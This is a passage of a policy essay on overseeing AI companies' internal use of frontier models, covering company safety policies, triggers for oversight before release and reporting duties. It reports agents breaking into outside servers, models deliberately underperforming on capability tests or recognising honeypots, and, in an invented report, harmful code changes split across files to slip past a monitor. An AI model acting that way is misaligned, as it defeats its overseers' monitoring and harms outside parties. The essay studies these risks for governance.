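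Anthropic's policy puts the stricter standards in a separate column of recommendations for the whole industry. At this threshold, they would require a developer to argue convincingly that even a malicious employee with the most access possible couldn't cause a catastrophe. This would probably require an internal usage policy that the chief executive could not bypass, and it would have to account for internal tools that are less restricted than the public product. This is the closest the policy comes to limiting model versions without refusals. Anthropic states that it "cannot commit" to following these recommendations on its own.

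Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. The worry is reasonable, and Anthropic does promise to delay development if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. But that condition may never hold, because several companies are close in capability.

### Checks and monitoring

The companies' daily practices may matter more than their thresholds. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, OpenAI relies on sandboxes, isolated environments that are supposed to contain the model. For internal deployment, it tests the model's alignment and closely monitors its behaviour. After release, it adds protection against misuse by customers.

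OpenAI distinguishes between studying a model and using it for work inside the company, which most laws do not. This distinction is less helpful for an automated researcher, which is both doing research and in internal use. Applying both sets of safeguards is sensible because such a system needs broad permissions and has many chances to misuse them.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring. Probes check the model's internal activity for warning signs, and another model reviews what the agent did. Suspicious cases go to an investigating agent, then to further automated investigation, and then to people, who respond. OpenAI now monitors every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. This corrects an imbalance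 from before the Hugging Face incident, when OpenAI monitored everyday coding more than dangerous tests.

吕 (2026), in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*, reports that Anthropic's automatic monitor checks every agent's action before it happens. Anthropic's August Risk Report also lists monitoring of training and evaluations, reviews of code changes, and sandboxes. These descriptions come from the companies, and outsiders have rarely been able to test them. Rein and Kaufman (2026) tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* and found gaps.

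In the Risk Report, Anthropic also concluded that some kinds of misaligned behaviour are more likely to cause a catastrophe through its own use of a model than through customers' use. Customers can still misuse a model in ways employees probably wouldn't. But for harm that starts with the model itself, this analysis suggests that an oversight duty taking effect only at release would come after the more dangerous period.

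### Fourteen days without capabilities research

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that, as an experiment, the company will not use each new model that advances the frontier for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" until 14 days after training it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the commitment in full and calls it hopelessly inadequate.

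Anthropic's rule reverses the usual legal treatment of research by treating one kind of research as the risky event. Chemical law exempts a substance while scientists experiment with it and regulates it once a factory depends on it. Under Anthropic's rule, an accountant could use the new model on the first day, but a researcher who wanted help designing the model's successor would have to wait.

Under the rule, staff can still use the new model for safety research, product code and office work, and they can keep doing capabilities research with the previous model. The commitment also doesn't specify any tests to complete during the 14 days. The 24-hour hold on Mythos Preview was shorter, but it came with tests and covered all use of the internal agent tools.

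If the company applies the rule strictly, it should still affect a lot of work. According to 吕, safety research used only about 6% of Anthropic's computing for AI research and development in a sample week in July, and about 12% of the part that AI drove. Most of the rest presumably aims at better models, but that work is hard to separate from safety research. For example, a method that lets a weak model supervise a strong one could make future models safer but could easily make them more useful too, and Anthropic decides whether to count it as safety research.

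It also determines when the 14 days begin. Training produces a series of checkpoints, saved copies of the model at different stages, and companies often test and use one while they train the next. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes starting the wait when the company files a fingerprint of a checkpoint with an auditor. Until the wait ended, staff could use that checkpoint only for safety testing, so the accountant would have to wait too. This would be a much clearer rule, though it would burden the company more.

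Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that if the company kept the 14-day rule throughout a rapid acceleration, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that research would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. These estimates are very uncertain, and both come from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their rough agreement isn't independent confirmation.

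Häggström's objection rests on simple arithmetic. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous systems. Even if all capabilities research stopped during each 14-day wait, the six pauses would total 12 weeks. Amodei himself calls the experiment a small first step. He wants a law requiring an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen.

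Lifland also compared the wait with another of Amodei's announcements, a delay of at least six weeks before Anthropic starts pretraining its next model. That delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. In this model, keeping a finished system away from research for two weeks postpones those capabilities more than delaying a training run for six weeks, provided the company repeats the wait with each new model. If that is even roughly right, a regulator who wanted to slow AI research automation should give at least as much attention to how companies use their models as to when they train them.

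### Models that might never be released

Waiting to use a model assumes that it will eventually become safe enough. In November 2026, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Her report drew on more than two dozen sources, who described models far more powerful than the public ones and hard to control even in internal tests.

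Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep future models internal, sell narrower products with limited access, or stop training stronger models. Neither company had announced a plan to do any of these, according to Faisal's (2026) summary of an Axios report for the news site Paktechstan. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

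Anthropic is right about this, and the point applies to its own next step. Six days later, it said it had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause protects the public from people who would misuse those models, but it does nothing about an agent that misbehaves inside the company. It may also lengthen the time staff rely on a model that no customer has seen. If a law's duties began at release, such a pause would postpone them too.

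Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 was an early set of rules that included an internal-only option. Under it, Meta would not release a model it judged "high" risk but could keep it available to a core research team, and would stop development only at "critical" risk. The framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Keeping a model inside the company made sense for these risks because outsiders are the main worry. It makes much less sense for AI research automation, for which the framework had no threshold.

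### Who can move the line

OpenAI's safety procedures separate research from internal deployment. Anthropic separates capabilities research from everything else and is willing to lose two weeks of that research for each new model. These lines are rough, but engineers can apparently work with them. The rules therefore answer one common objection to regulating internal use, that nobody could say where research ends.

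The companies can also change these rules. The first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and its more ambitious safeguards are now mostly recommendations or goals. It had already made smaller changes. In 2024, after finishing one set of tests three days late, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that rushed tests would be worse. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that one of its security standards had to withstand, although insiders have the easiest access to a model in internal use.

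Fortune (2025) reported that under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Not every change is a retreat. While preparing the new version, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which must have been expensive. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, demand outside reviews of Risk Reports and veto the choice of reviewer. In November, Anthropic declared that it had met its research threshold, though it could have waited for firmer evidence. It made the declaration in a securities filing,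 where a misleading statement can have legal consequences.

Rules that a company can rewrite are weakest when following them would set the company back most, such as when a rival is ahead and the newest model is the best way to catch up. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning.

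California can penalise a large developer that breaks its published framework, but Anthropic addresses the state's requirements in a separate document, so breaching its Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't automatically break the law. The 14-day wait is an experiment that Anthropic could end before the first 14 days are up.

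## Events that could trigger oversight before release

A law could fix the moment when a company's duties begin, so that the company couldn't change it. In most AI laws, this trigger is the model's release. Lawmakers who want an earlier trigger have at least eight options: the company's spending, the computing power used in training, a test result, the model's first use for real work, new permissions, the extent of use, a serious incident, and a measured acceleration of AI research.

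An invented timeline makes them easier to compare. A company with 5,000 employees trains a model for 90 days and finishes on day 0.

- On day 10, a small team starts testing the model for dangerous abilities.
- On day 20, 50 researchers start working with it. Each runs 20 agents, which can launch training runs.
- On day 40, every employee gets coding agents built on the model. About 10,000 agents now run at any time, and they can change production code, the code behind live products.
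- On day 70, the company starts training a successor with the agents' help.
- On day 120, it releases the model.

If duties began at release, the researchers would already have used the model for 100 days, and its successor would have been in training for 50.

### Company spending

The earliest trigger is a developer's overall spending, regardless of which models it builds. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should cover large AI developers as organisations. Their sample wording applies to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Under this wording, the company in the timeline would probably have duties before training began, more than 210 days before release.

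American law regulates drugs one by one because a drug doesn't usually become riskier after it leaves the factory. It regulates many financial firms as institutions because a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight. An AI company using its own model is much more like the bank, because the risk depends heavily on the company's security, monitoring and permissions, which managers can change in an afternoon.

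A spending test would also cover a company that sells nothing, unlike California's revenue test. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's proposed rules would apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

A company could try to stay below the limit by splitting its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related firms as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that this would be obvious. They admit they have a weaker answer for small companies that acquire dangerous abilities cheaply.

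A spending trigger identifies the companies that a regulator should watch, but its main weakness for internal use is that it doesn't show when a model goes into use. A company's spending is much the same on day 5, when nobody is using the model, as on day 45, when 10,000 agents are using it.

### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a company uses to train a model. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models?* compares it to counting how often the beads move on an abacus. For a language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

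training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights. Many large models use only some of them to process a given token, and these are called the active parameters. Each active parameter takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model reads a token. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more, for a total of about six.

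Suppose the model has 1 trillion (10^12) active parameters and the company trains it on 20 trillion (2 × 10^13) tokens:

6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

This is above the 10^26 threshold in California and New York. If training runs at a steady pace, the model reaches 10^26 operations after 75 of the 90 days, on day −15, which is 135 days before release. It would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 in the second week of training.

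Compute is useful as a trigger because the company can calculate it before training starts, and a run large enough to trigger oversight needs so many chips that it is hard to hide. Caputo (2025) adds that regulators could use pretraining compute to predict roughly what a new model could do, because abilities rose with compute in a fairly regular way.

That prediction is now much less reliable, partly because of post-training, the training done after pretraining. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. A far smaller version, o1-mini, could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would almost certainly not have met SB 1047's compute threshold. Post-training once took about 1% of a model's training compute. By 2025, industry observers estimated its share at 10 to 20%, and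 many expected it to keep rising.

Suppose a company pretrains a model with 800 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens. This takes 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just under the American threshold. If post-training makes up 15% of all operations, the total is about 1.13 × 10^26, just over the threshold. The law would then apply only if it counts post-training as well as pretraining.

The amount of compute attributed to a model depends on whether discarded versions count. A company may train three versions of a model from the same starting point and keep the best one. If the shared training took 8 × 10^25 operations and each version took another 1.5 × 10^25, the model it kept used 9.5 × 10^25 and the whole project used 1.25 × 10^26. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that leaving out discarded versions and repeated work would let developers hide a large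 part of their development from oversight. It also favours counting the "teacher" models from which a company distils a smaller one.

Heavy use of compute at run time is even harder to account for in a measure based on training compute. Reading or writing one token takes about two operations per active parameter, or about 2 × 10^12 operations for the model in the timeline. A reply of 1,000 tokens therefore takes about 2 × 10^15 operations. If the model instead works on the same problem for a million tokens, it uses a thousand times as many, about 2 × 10^18, and will often do much better if the problem is difficult. Its training compute is 1.2 × 10^26 operations in both cases.

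If the agents discover a method that halves the computing needed, the company could build an equally capable successor with 6 × 10^25 operations, staying below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the law should cover the successor anyway because a covered model helped design it, and how much human researchers would have to contribute to exempt it, though any answer would be rather arbitrary.

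### A test result

A more direct trigger for duties would be a model showing a dangerous ability, which is how the companies' own thresholds work. In the timeline, this could happen on day 10, before anyone relies on the model. This trigger would also cover a small model that was surprisingly good at hacking.

But a company can avoid this trigger by not investigating closely what its models can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that the trigger would give developers a "perverse" incentive to do this, when the public currently depends on them to find out. A law could require the tests, but someone would still have to check that the company ran them properly. The company could also train its model to do badly on them. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* says auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on research tasks, which should bring out hidden abilities,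 and by having AI systems search the company's research for signs of such training.

Even an accurate test result can mislead if the company no longer uses the model in the setup that was tested. For example, evaluators may give the model basic tools and an hour for each task on day 10, but by day 40 the same model has access to the company's whole codebase and can work overnight.

It is also hard to choose a test for automating AI research. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, describe a survey of 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked this automation as a serious or primary risk. But researchers in the survey doubted that anyone could define an effective red line for it. One said that making a line more concrete moves it further from the risk people worry about. That may be too pessimistic, but a test of how fast a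 model optimises code doesn't measure whether it can choose a good research question.

### First use and new permissions

Under SB 1047, a developer's main duties would have begun with any use of the model other than training or evaluating it. In the timeline, they would have begun on day 20, which is 100 days before release and 50 days before the successor's training begins.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) offers a definition that would exclude trivial uses by focusing on "privileged tasks", which materially shape the developer's AI research, development or infrastructure. Examples include writing training code, generating training data, evaluating models, doing safety research and maintaining core systems. The 50 researchers' use of the model would count, but an accountant's use of it for a spreadsheet wouldn't.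 Evaluating other models also counts, so the duty would begin on day 10 if the testing team asked the new model to grade an older model's answers that day. SB 1047's exemption wouldn't have covered that use, because the new model would be evaluating a different one.

A company that disliked either version would probably call its early use "evaluation", even if the 50 researchers spent two months using the model for their normal work. Kwon and Casper accept that rules based on what a system does target the right thing, but regulators can't easily verify what companies report about it. Starting the duty when anyone outside a named testing team gets access would help, since access records usually show the date. The law would also need to cover unfinished versions of the model, or staff could start using one on day −10.

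Giving a model new permissions also leaves a record. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) includes lists of AI permissions among the easiest ways for a company to track how automation affects oversight. In the timeline, the model gets permission to launch training runs on day 20 and to change production code on day 40. A trigger based on internet access might come earlier or never, depending on how the company had set up its tests.

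A trigger based on a list of permissions follows the potential for harm more closely than one based on first use, and a regulator could apply it again whenever the company gave its agents more power. But it covers only permissions that someone grants. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had internet access that OpenAI had not meant to give them. A list can also miss combinations. If one agent can read passwords, another can use the internet, and the two can exchange messages, together they can do things that neither could do alone.

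A company could also keep the agent's formal permissions narrow and have an employee approve every action. That would be a safeguard if the employee understood what the agent was doing. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote in 2026, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". An employee who approves a thousand changes a day without reading them adds very little protection, so the law should treat the agent as having permission to make those changes itself.

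### The extent of use

A trigger based on extent would be closer to the word "extensively" in the California and New York laws, but would set a numerical threshold. The choice of threshold greatly affects when the duty begins. With a threshold of 500 running copies, it begins on day 20, when the researchers start their 1,000 agents. With a threshold of 5,000 copies or 1,000 employees, it begins on day 40.

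Kwon and Casper suggest a threshold based on the total compute used to run a model. This would be harder to manipulate and would restrict how much a company could do with the model before having to comply. Suppose the threshold is 1% of the model's training compute, or 1.2 × 10^24 operations. At 2 × 10^12 operations per token, the company could process 600 billion tokens before reaching it.

If each agent reads and writes 5 million tokens a day, the researchers' 1,000 agents process 5 billion a day, or 100 billion between day 20 and day 40. The 10,000 agents then process 50 billion a day and use up the remaining 500 billion in ten days, so the duty begins on day 50, 70 days before release. But if the limit were 10% of training compute, the company wouldn't reach it until day 158, more than a month after release. A regulator would have to choose the figure with very little experience.

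Regulators could instead look at how the company divides its computing. Charnock and colleagues want developers to report the share of their computing for running models internally that goes to internally deployed models, averaged over the previous month. A monthly average is harder to distort with one quiet day, but it responds slowly to changes. If the new model's share rose from 4% to 40% on day 40, the 30-day average wouldn't pass 20% until day 54. The company could also lower the new model's share by running its older models more.

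The AI Futures Project, which wants to limit the share of computing that companies use for research, describes a way around such a limit. A company could have an outside customer use its model to produce training data and send the data back. This would look like ordinary customer use, although it helped to build the model's successor. The project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data.

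None of these measures shows how long the agents work without supervision. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report whether agents usually run for seconds, minutes, hours or days without a person steering them, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. These are sensible additions because a thousand agents that stop for instructions every minute are much easier to control than a hundred that work alone all weekend.

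### Incidents and faster research

An incident is the most convincing reason for a regulator to get involved, since something has already gone wrong. It can also expose a danger that every other trigger missed. Suppose that, in the timeline, one of the researchers' agents breaks into another company's server on day 25 and nobody notices until day 45. The duty begins on day 45, which is 75 days before release but 20 days after the break-in. The delay could easily be longer, as it was for Anthropic's break-in of January 2026, which the company found in August. A company that monitors its agents badly would discover fewer incidents and therefore have fewer duties.

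Incidents are also hard to define. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points to a 2022 American law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. Four years later, a reportable "critical" incident still had no settled definition. AI agents make the choice harder because they produce so many possible warnings. Anthropic would have around 100,000 reports a week if every suspicious transcript counted, but counting only deaths and injuries would exclude the attack on Hugging Face.

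Kwon and Casper add that incident reports cover failures but not the ordinary operations that came before them. A model that quietly inserts a flaw into its successor may cause no incident until much later. This trigger is a valuable addition to the others, but it would be a bad choice as the only one.

Measured acceleration has an even longer delay, though interest in it has grown quickly. In a July 2026 letter, according to the Institute for Progress, more than 1,300 people who work at frontier AI companies asked the US government to prepare to "pace" automated AI research in coordination with other countries. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement among its principles for a law, and these limits would require a way to measure speed.

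Chan and colleagues propose several indicators, including how researchers spend their time, how many researchers a company employs, and what share of its research spending goes to capital rather than staff. They recommend using several together because each can mislead. For example, capital's share would rise if chips became more expensive, even if AI did no more of the research. Bodkin and colleagues add that it is hard to know what value of any such indicator would mean the risk was too high. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has set levels at which its published measurements of automation would lead to limits. Anthropic has a threshold for the overall pace of progress, but crossing it didn't require the company to stop.

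If the coding agents double the pace of research from day 40 and the company needs 90 days of data to be confident of this, the trigger comes on day 130, ten days after release. People inside the company may well notice sooner. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei dated the recent acceleration to roughly that summer, so the head of a leading company recognised it within a few months. But recognising acceleration is easier than proving it to a regulator. It seems more useful for deciding how strict industry-wide rules should be than for deciding when to examine one model.

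### When each trigger would begin a duty

The dates below depend on the invented figures, and some would move a lot if the thresholds changed.

| Trigger | Example | Day | Days before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company spending | More than $1 billion a year on AI research | Before −90 | More than 210 |
| Training compute | 10^26 operations | −15 | 135 |
| Test result | Model shows a listed dangerous ability | 10 | 110 |
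| First use | Anything except training or evaluating the model | 20 | 100 |
| Permission | Agents can launch training runs | 20 | 100 |
| Permission | Agents can change production code | 40 | 80 |
| Number of users | 1,000 employees | 40 | 80 |
| Serious incident | Company discovers a break-in | 45 | 75 |
| Computing used to run the model | 1% of training compute | 50 | 70 |
| Share of internal computing | 20%, averaged over 30 days | 54 | 66 |
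| Acceleration | Pace of research doubles for 90 days | 130 | None: 10 days after |

First use and permission to launch training runs are probably the best-timed triggers, because the model is ready to test and the company does not yet rely on it. Earlier, on day −15, the company has no finished model to examine and may still abandon the project. By day 54, the regulator has plenty of evidence about how staff use the model, but only 16 days before work on the successor begins.

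### When do small updates make a new model?

In the table, the model stays the same after day 0. Suppose instead that from day 40 the company retrains it every night on that day's work, and each retraining raises its score on a test of research ability by 0.5%. One night's change would be too small to count as a new model. But after the 80 nights before release, the model that customers receive would score about 49% higher than the one the company tested (1.005^80 ≈ 1.49).

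Existing rules mostly let the company decide when changes matter. Kwon and Casper explain that the EU's Code of Practice requires an updated report when a model's capabilities change materially, for example through access to additional tools or more computing at run time. California requires each large developer to explain in its framework how it determines that it has modified a model enough to require new disclosures. Under either rule, a company could judge each of the 80 updates immaterial.

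The obvious fix is to compare each version with the last one the company assessed, not with the previous night's. If a 5% rise requires a new assessment, the company needs one on day 50 and then every ten days. This would be a lot of work, and some of the rises might only be noise in the test. With a limit of 20%, it needs assessments on days 77 and 114, which seems more manageable, but the model could improve by nearly 20% between assessments.

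Test scores also stop being informative once a model can solve nearly every task in the test. Charnock and colleagues note that this may be happening to two benchmarks they would otherwise recommend for tracking AI research ability. A model that solves 90% of the tasks can't improve its score by 20%, however much more capable it becomes.

Fixed intervals avoid arguments about what counts as a material change. If the company has to assess its models every 90 days, it does so on day 10 and day 100. But the day-10 assessment comes before the researchers start work, and by day 100 the successor has been in training for a month. If important changes happened at random times, the next assessment would come 45 days later on average. A company could also make its biggest change the day after an assessment. It would still have to retest old models that it had barely changed.

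Reassessing a model after each change is faster and wastes less effort than reassessing it on a fixed schedule, but it depends more on the company's honesty. Charnock and colleagues sensibly combine the two approaches by asking for benchmark results at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. The company can still dispute which updates are "major", but it can delay the results by at most 90 days that way.

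Kwon and Casper point out that a company may also turn one tested internal system into several variants, which then develop separately. A regulator could ask the company to assess the most capable variant and the one with the broadest permissions. Testing every variant would be impractical, and letting the company choose would encourage it to pick the least risky one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would require a covered company to report, at regular intervals, any major new capability or dangerous tendency in anything it was training, storing or deploying. Between reports, the company would disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm, whether it called the result a new model, an update or a new system. This is an improvement because it avoids having to define a new model, so companies couldn't escape a duty by calling a model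 "version 5.1" instead of "version 6". They could still argue that a gain wasn't substantial, but they would then be arguing about the risk.

### Combining triggers

A law can impose a duty when any one of several triggers occurs, or only when all of them do. Suppose a trigger based on a model's permissions catches 80% of dangerous internal deployments but also flags 20% of harmless ones. Suppose also that a capability test has the same rates, and that its errors are independent of the first trigger's.

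| Rule | Dangerous deployments caught | False alarms among harmless ones |
|---|---|---|
| Either trigger alone | 80% | 20% |
| At least one of the two | 96% | 36% |
| Both together | 64% | 4% |

If either trigger is enough, the law misses a dangerous deployment only when both fail, which happens in 20% × 20% = 4% of cases. If the law requires both, it rarely triggers oversight of a harmless project but misses more than a third of the dangerous ones. In practice the mistakes wouldn't be independent, because the same company supplies the evidence for both triggers. A company that hides one fact from the regulator may well hide the other, so a second trigger would add less protection than the table indicates.

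False alarms create paperwork, and they could also delay safety research or lead a company to avoid useful tests. They would take up the time of the few officials who understand the technology. But missing a real case could be much worse, particularly if the model had already influenced its successor. That is a good reason to accept a fair number of false alarms when the duty they trigger is light.

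It makes sense to require several triggers together when deciding which companies to cover. Anthropic's proposal does this, so a start-up doesn't have to monitor every experiment its staff run. Once a company is covered, any one of several events should be enough to start a duty for a particular model.

For example, a law could cover developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A developer would have to assess a model when someone outside the testing team first used it, or when agents running on it gained a listed permission. The developer would reassess the model after each further listed permission, a 20% rise in its test score, or a serious incident, and every 90 days regardless.

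Leaving aside the invented break-in, the company in the timeline would assess its model on days 20, 40, 77 and 114. The same rule would cover the successor even if it needed only half the training compute. The rule would also apply if an accountant tried the model on one spreadsheet on day 12. That false alarm would be tolerable if the company had to send a one-page notice, but not if it had to wait three months for permission.

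## What a trigger would require of a company, and how compliance could be checked

The same trigger could impose very different duties on a company. In the invented timeline, the company could write a one-page notice in an afternoon, but a three-month wait from day 20 would keep its researchers from using the model until day 110, ten days before the planned release.

### Six duties, from lightest to heaviest

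| Duty | What officials receive | What they could do next | Main cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep records | Nothing until they ask | Inspect the records after a complaint or accident | Storing and organising logs |
| Notify | The model's name, the date staff began using it and a contact | Ask questions or arrange a test | A page of paperwork per model |
| File a confidential risk report | The company's evidence that its use of the model is safe | Challenge the argument or request the data behind it | Specialists' time, mostly for the first report |
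| Allow outside testing | Findings from people who have examined the system | Press for repairs or narrower permissions | Staff time, secure workspaces and some exposure of secrets |
| Wait a set period | A report they can read before use begins | Object before the deadline | Delayed use of its best model |
| Obtain approval | A full application | Refuse it or attach conditions | A delay with no fixed end |

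Keeping records is the least burdensome duty, and every other duty depends on it. Kwon and Casper suggest that companies keep auditable logs of changes to a system, evaluation results and incidents. These logs won't prevent a first accident, but without them nobody could work out what happened.

Officials also need a legal power to intervene, such as the power to issue suspension orders in the proposed FRONTIER Act, because records, notices and reports don't stop anything by themselves. A notice helps officials use that power in time.

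If officials do nothing, a company can go ahead once a set wait ends, as in drug law, but under an approval rule it can't. An understaffed office could therefore hold up a safe model for months under an approval rule. But if nobody reads the report during a set wait, the wait delays the company without protecting the public.

### A report that argues the model is safe to use

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, written by Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes a single standard for the confidential risk report, meant to satisfy California, New York and the EU's Code of Practice. The company would write a "safety case", a structured, evidence-backed argument that its internal use of a model is acceptably safe.

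The safety case covers harm from a model that misbehaves on its own and from an insider who misuses, alters or steals the model. For each, the company examines means, motive and opportunity.

For a misbehaving model, means are the abilities it would need to do harm and hide it. The company could report the model's scores on research tests and the share of the company's real software tasks it can complete. Evidence about motive includes "honeypot" tests, in which the model seems to have an unwatched chance to act against its developer. Opportunity depends on the model's permissions and how well the company monitors it. For an insider, the company would report how much the model adds to what public tools offer, how the company vets staff, and how many people can access the model's weights or a version that doesn't refuse requests.

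Delaney and colleagues expect arguments about means to weaken as models improve, and arguments about motive to matter most in the long run. This is worrying because motive is hard to measure. A model may behave well in a honeypot only because it recognises the test.

Under the proposal, a company must report on a system that is riskier than anything it has released, for example because the system is more capable or has fewer safeguards. The company has 14 days to submit a new safety case when it has none or when a change undermines the old one. Otherwise it reports every three months. In the timeline, if the 14 days start when staff begin using the model, the first report is due on day 34. The agents get access to production code on day 40, so an update is due on day 54, after they have been changing that code for two weeks. Officials therefore get a prompt explanation, but they have no chance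 to object before the company starts using the model or gives it more access.

The company would have to include the strongest counterarguments to its own conclusions, state its uncertainty and explain any evidence it left out. Details about insiders would go in a separate confidential annex, since they could show a malicious employee how to avoid detection.

The weakest part of the proposal is its standard for acceptable risk. The company has to argue that its internal use poses no "meaningfully greater" risk than publicly available AI and other tools. That comparison works when the concern is an employee who wants help making a weapon, because the employee could ask a public model instead. But no public chatbot can start a training run on the company's servers, so an agent with that permission always adds some risk. Officials would have to decide how much added risk to accept, and the word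 "meaningfully" gives them little guidance.

### A fixed list of questions

In a paper for a workshop at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Charnock and colleagues ask companies to answer set questions in four categories. Companies could object to each category for a different reason.

| Category | Typical questions | Why a company might object |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How is the model related to public ones, and where is it much better? | Rivals could learn about a new training run |
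| Usage | Which tasks does it do, and how much do people supervise it? | The answers could reveal how the company builds models |
| Safety mitigations | What safeguards apply, and has anyone tried to make the model fool them? | An attacker, or a misaligned model, could learn where the gaps are |
| Governance | Which uses are banned, who has access, and how does the company review its rules? | Weak procedures would be embarrassing |

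They would address most of these objections by publishing a general summary and giving the details only to regulators or trusted outsiders. They also prefer a regular report to a section in the safety document that accompanies a release, because that document could leave out internal work that contributed nothing to the released model.

The paper lists four priorities for companies that can't answer everything: which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it would respond, where its internal model differs from public ones, what safeguards the company has, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The last is probably the most useful because the answer is a number that an auditor can check. A company could answer the other three with vague assurances.

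Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost to come at the start, when a company has to inventory its internal models, but they don't estimate it. They also warn that pressure to publish could discourage a company from examining its own practices closely.

Set questions make it easier to compare companies, while a safety case shows how the facts fit together. For example, a model with broad permissions might be safe if the monitoring is excellent, but separate answers about permissions and monitoring wouldn't settle that. A regulator could reasonably ask for short answers about every model and a full safety case only for the riskiest. In Washington, the group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed in October 2026 that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

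### A short report on a coding agent

Suppose the company in the timeline reports on the coding agent it gave all its staff on day 40. Drawing on both proposals, and with invented figures, the report might read:

- System: a coding agent built on an unreleased model. All 5,000 employees can use it, and about 10,000 copies run at any time.
- Comparison with public models: it completes 70% of a sample of our own software tasks. Our best released model completes 45%.
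- Permissions: it can read most company code and change production code. Researchers' agents can also start training runs.
- Human review: engineers review 30% of its changes before they go live. Another AI model reviews the rest.
- Behaviour: in 500 honeypot tests, it took the chance to do harm twice.
- Monitoring: we planted 200 harmful changes, and the monitor caught 184.
- Incidents: three agents used passwords they had found in old files. We have replaced the passwords.
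- Why we think this use is safe: the agent rarely tries to do harm, the monitor catches most attempts, and we can reverse a code change within an hour.
- Strongest objection: the agent may have recognised the honeypots. Of the 16 harmful changes the monitor missed, 12 were split across several files.

A careful official would worry about the 12 split changes. The monitor caught 92% of the planted changes, but an agent that had learned the monitor's weakness could split every harmful change and get caught much less often. The official could ask the company to have an engineer review all changes of this kind until the monitor improves, which is a much narrower demand than withdrawing the agent.

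### Information that officials need before they can ask for it

Officials can ask for such a report only if they know that the law covers the company and its model. Kwon and Casper describe this as circular. A regulator normally establishes that an activity falls under the law before it demands information and checks compliance. But the facts that would show the law covers an internal model, such as its training compute, abilities and uses, may be facts the regulator can't demand until it has shown that the law applies.

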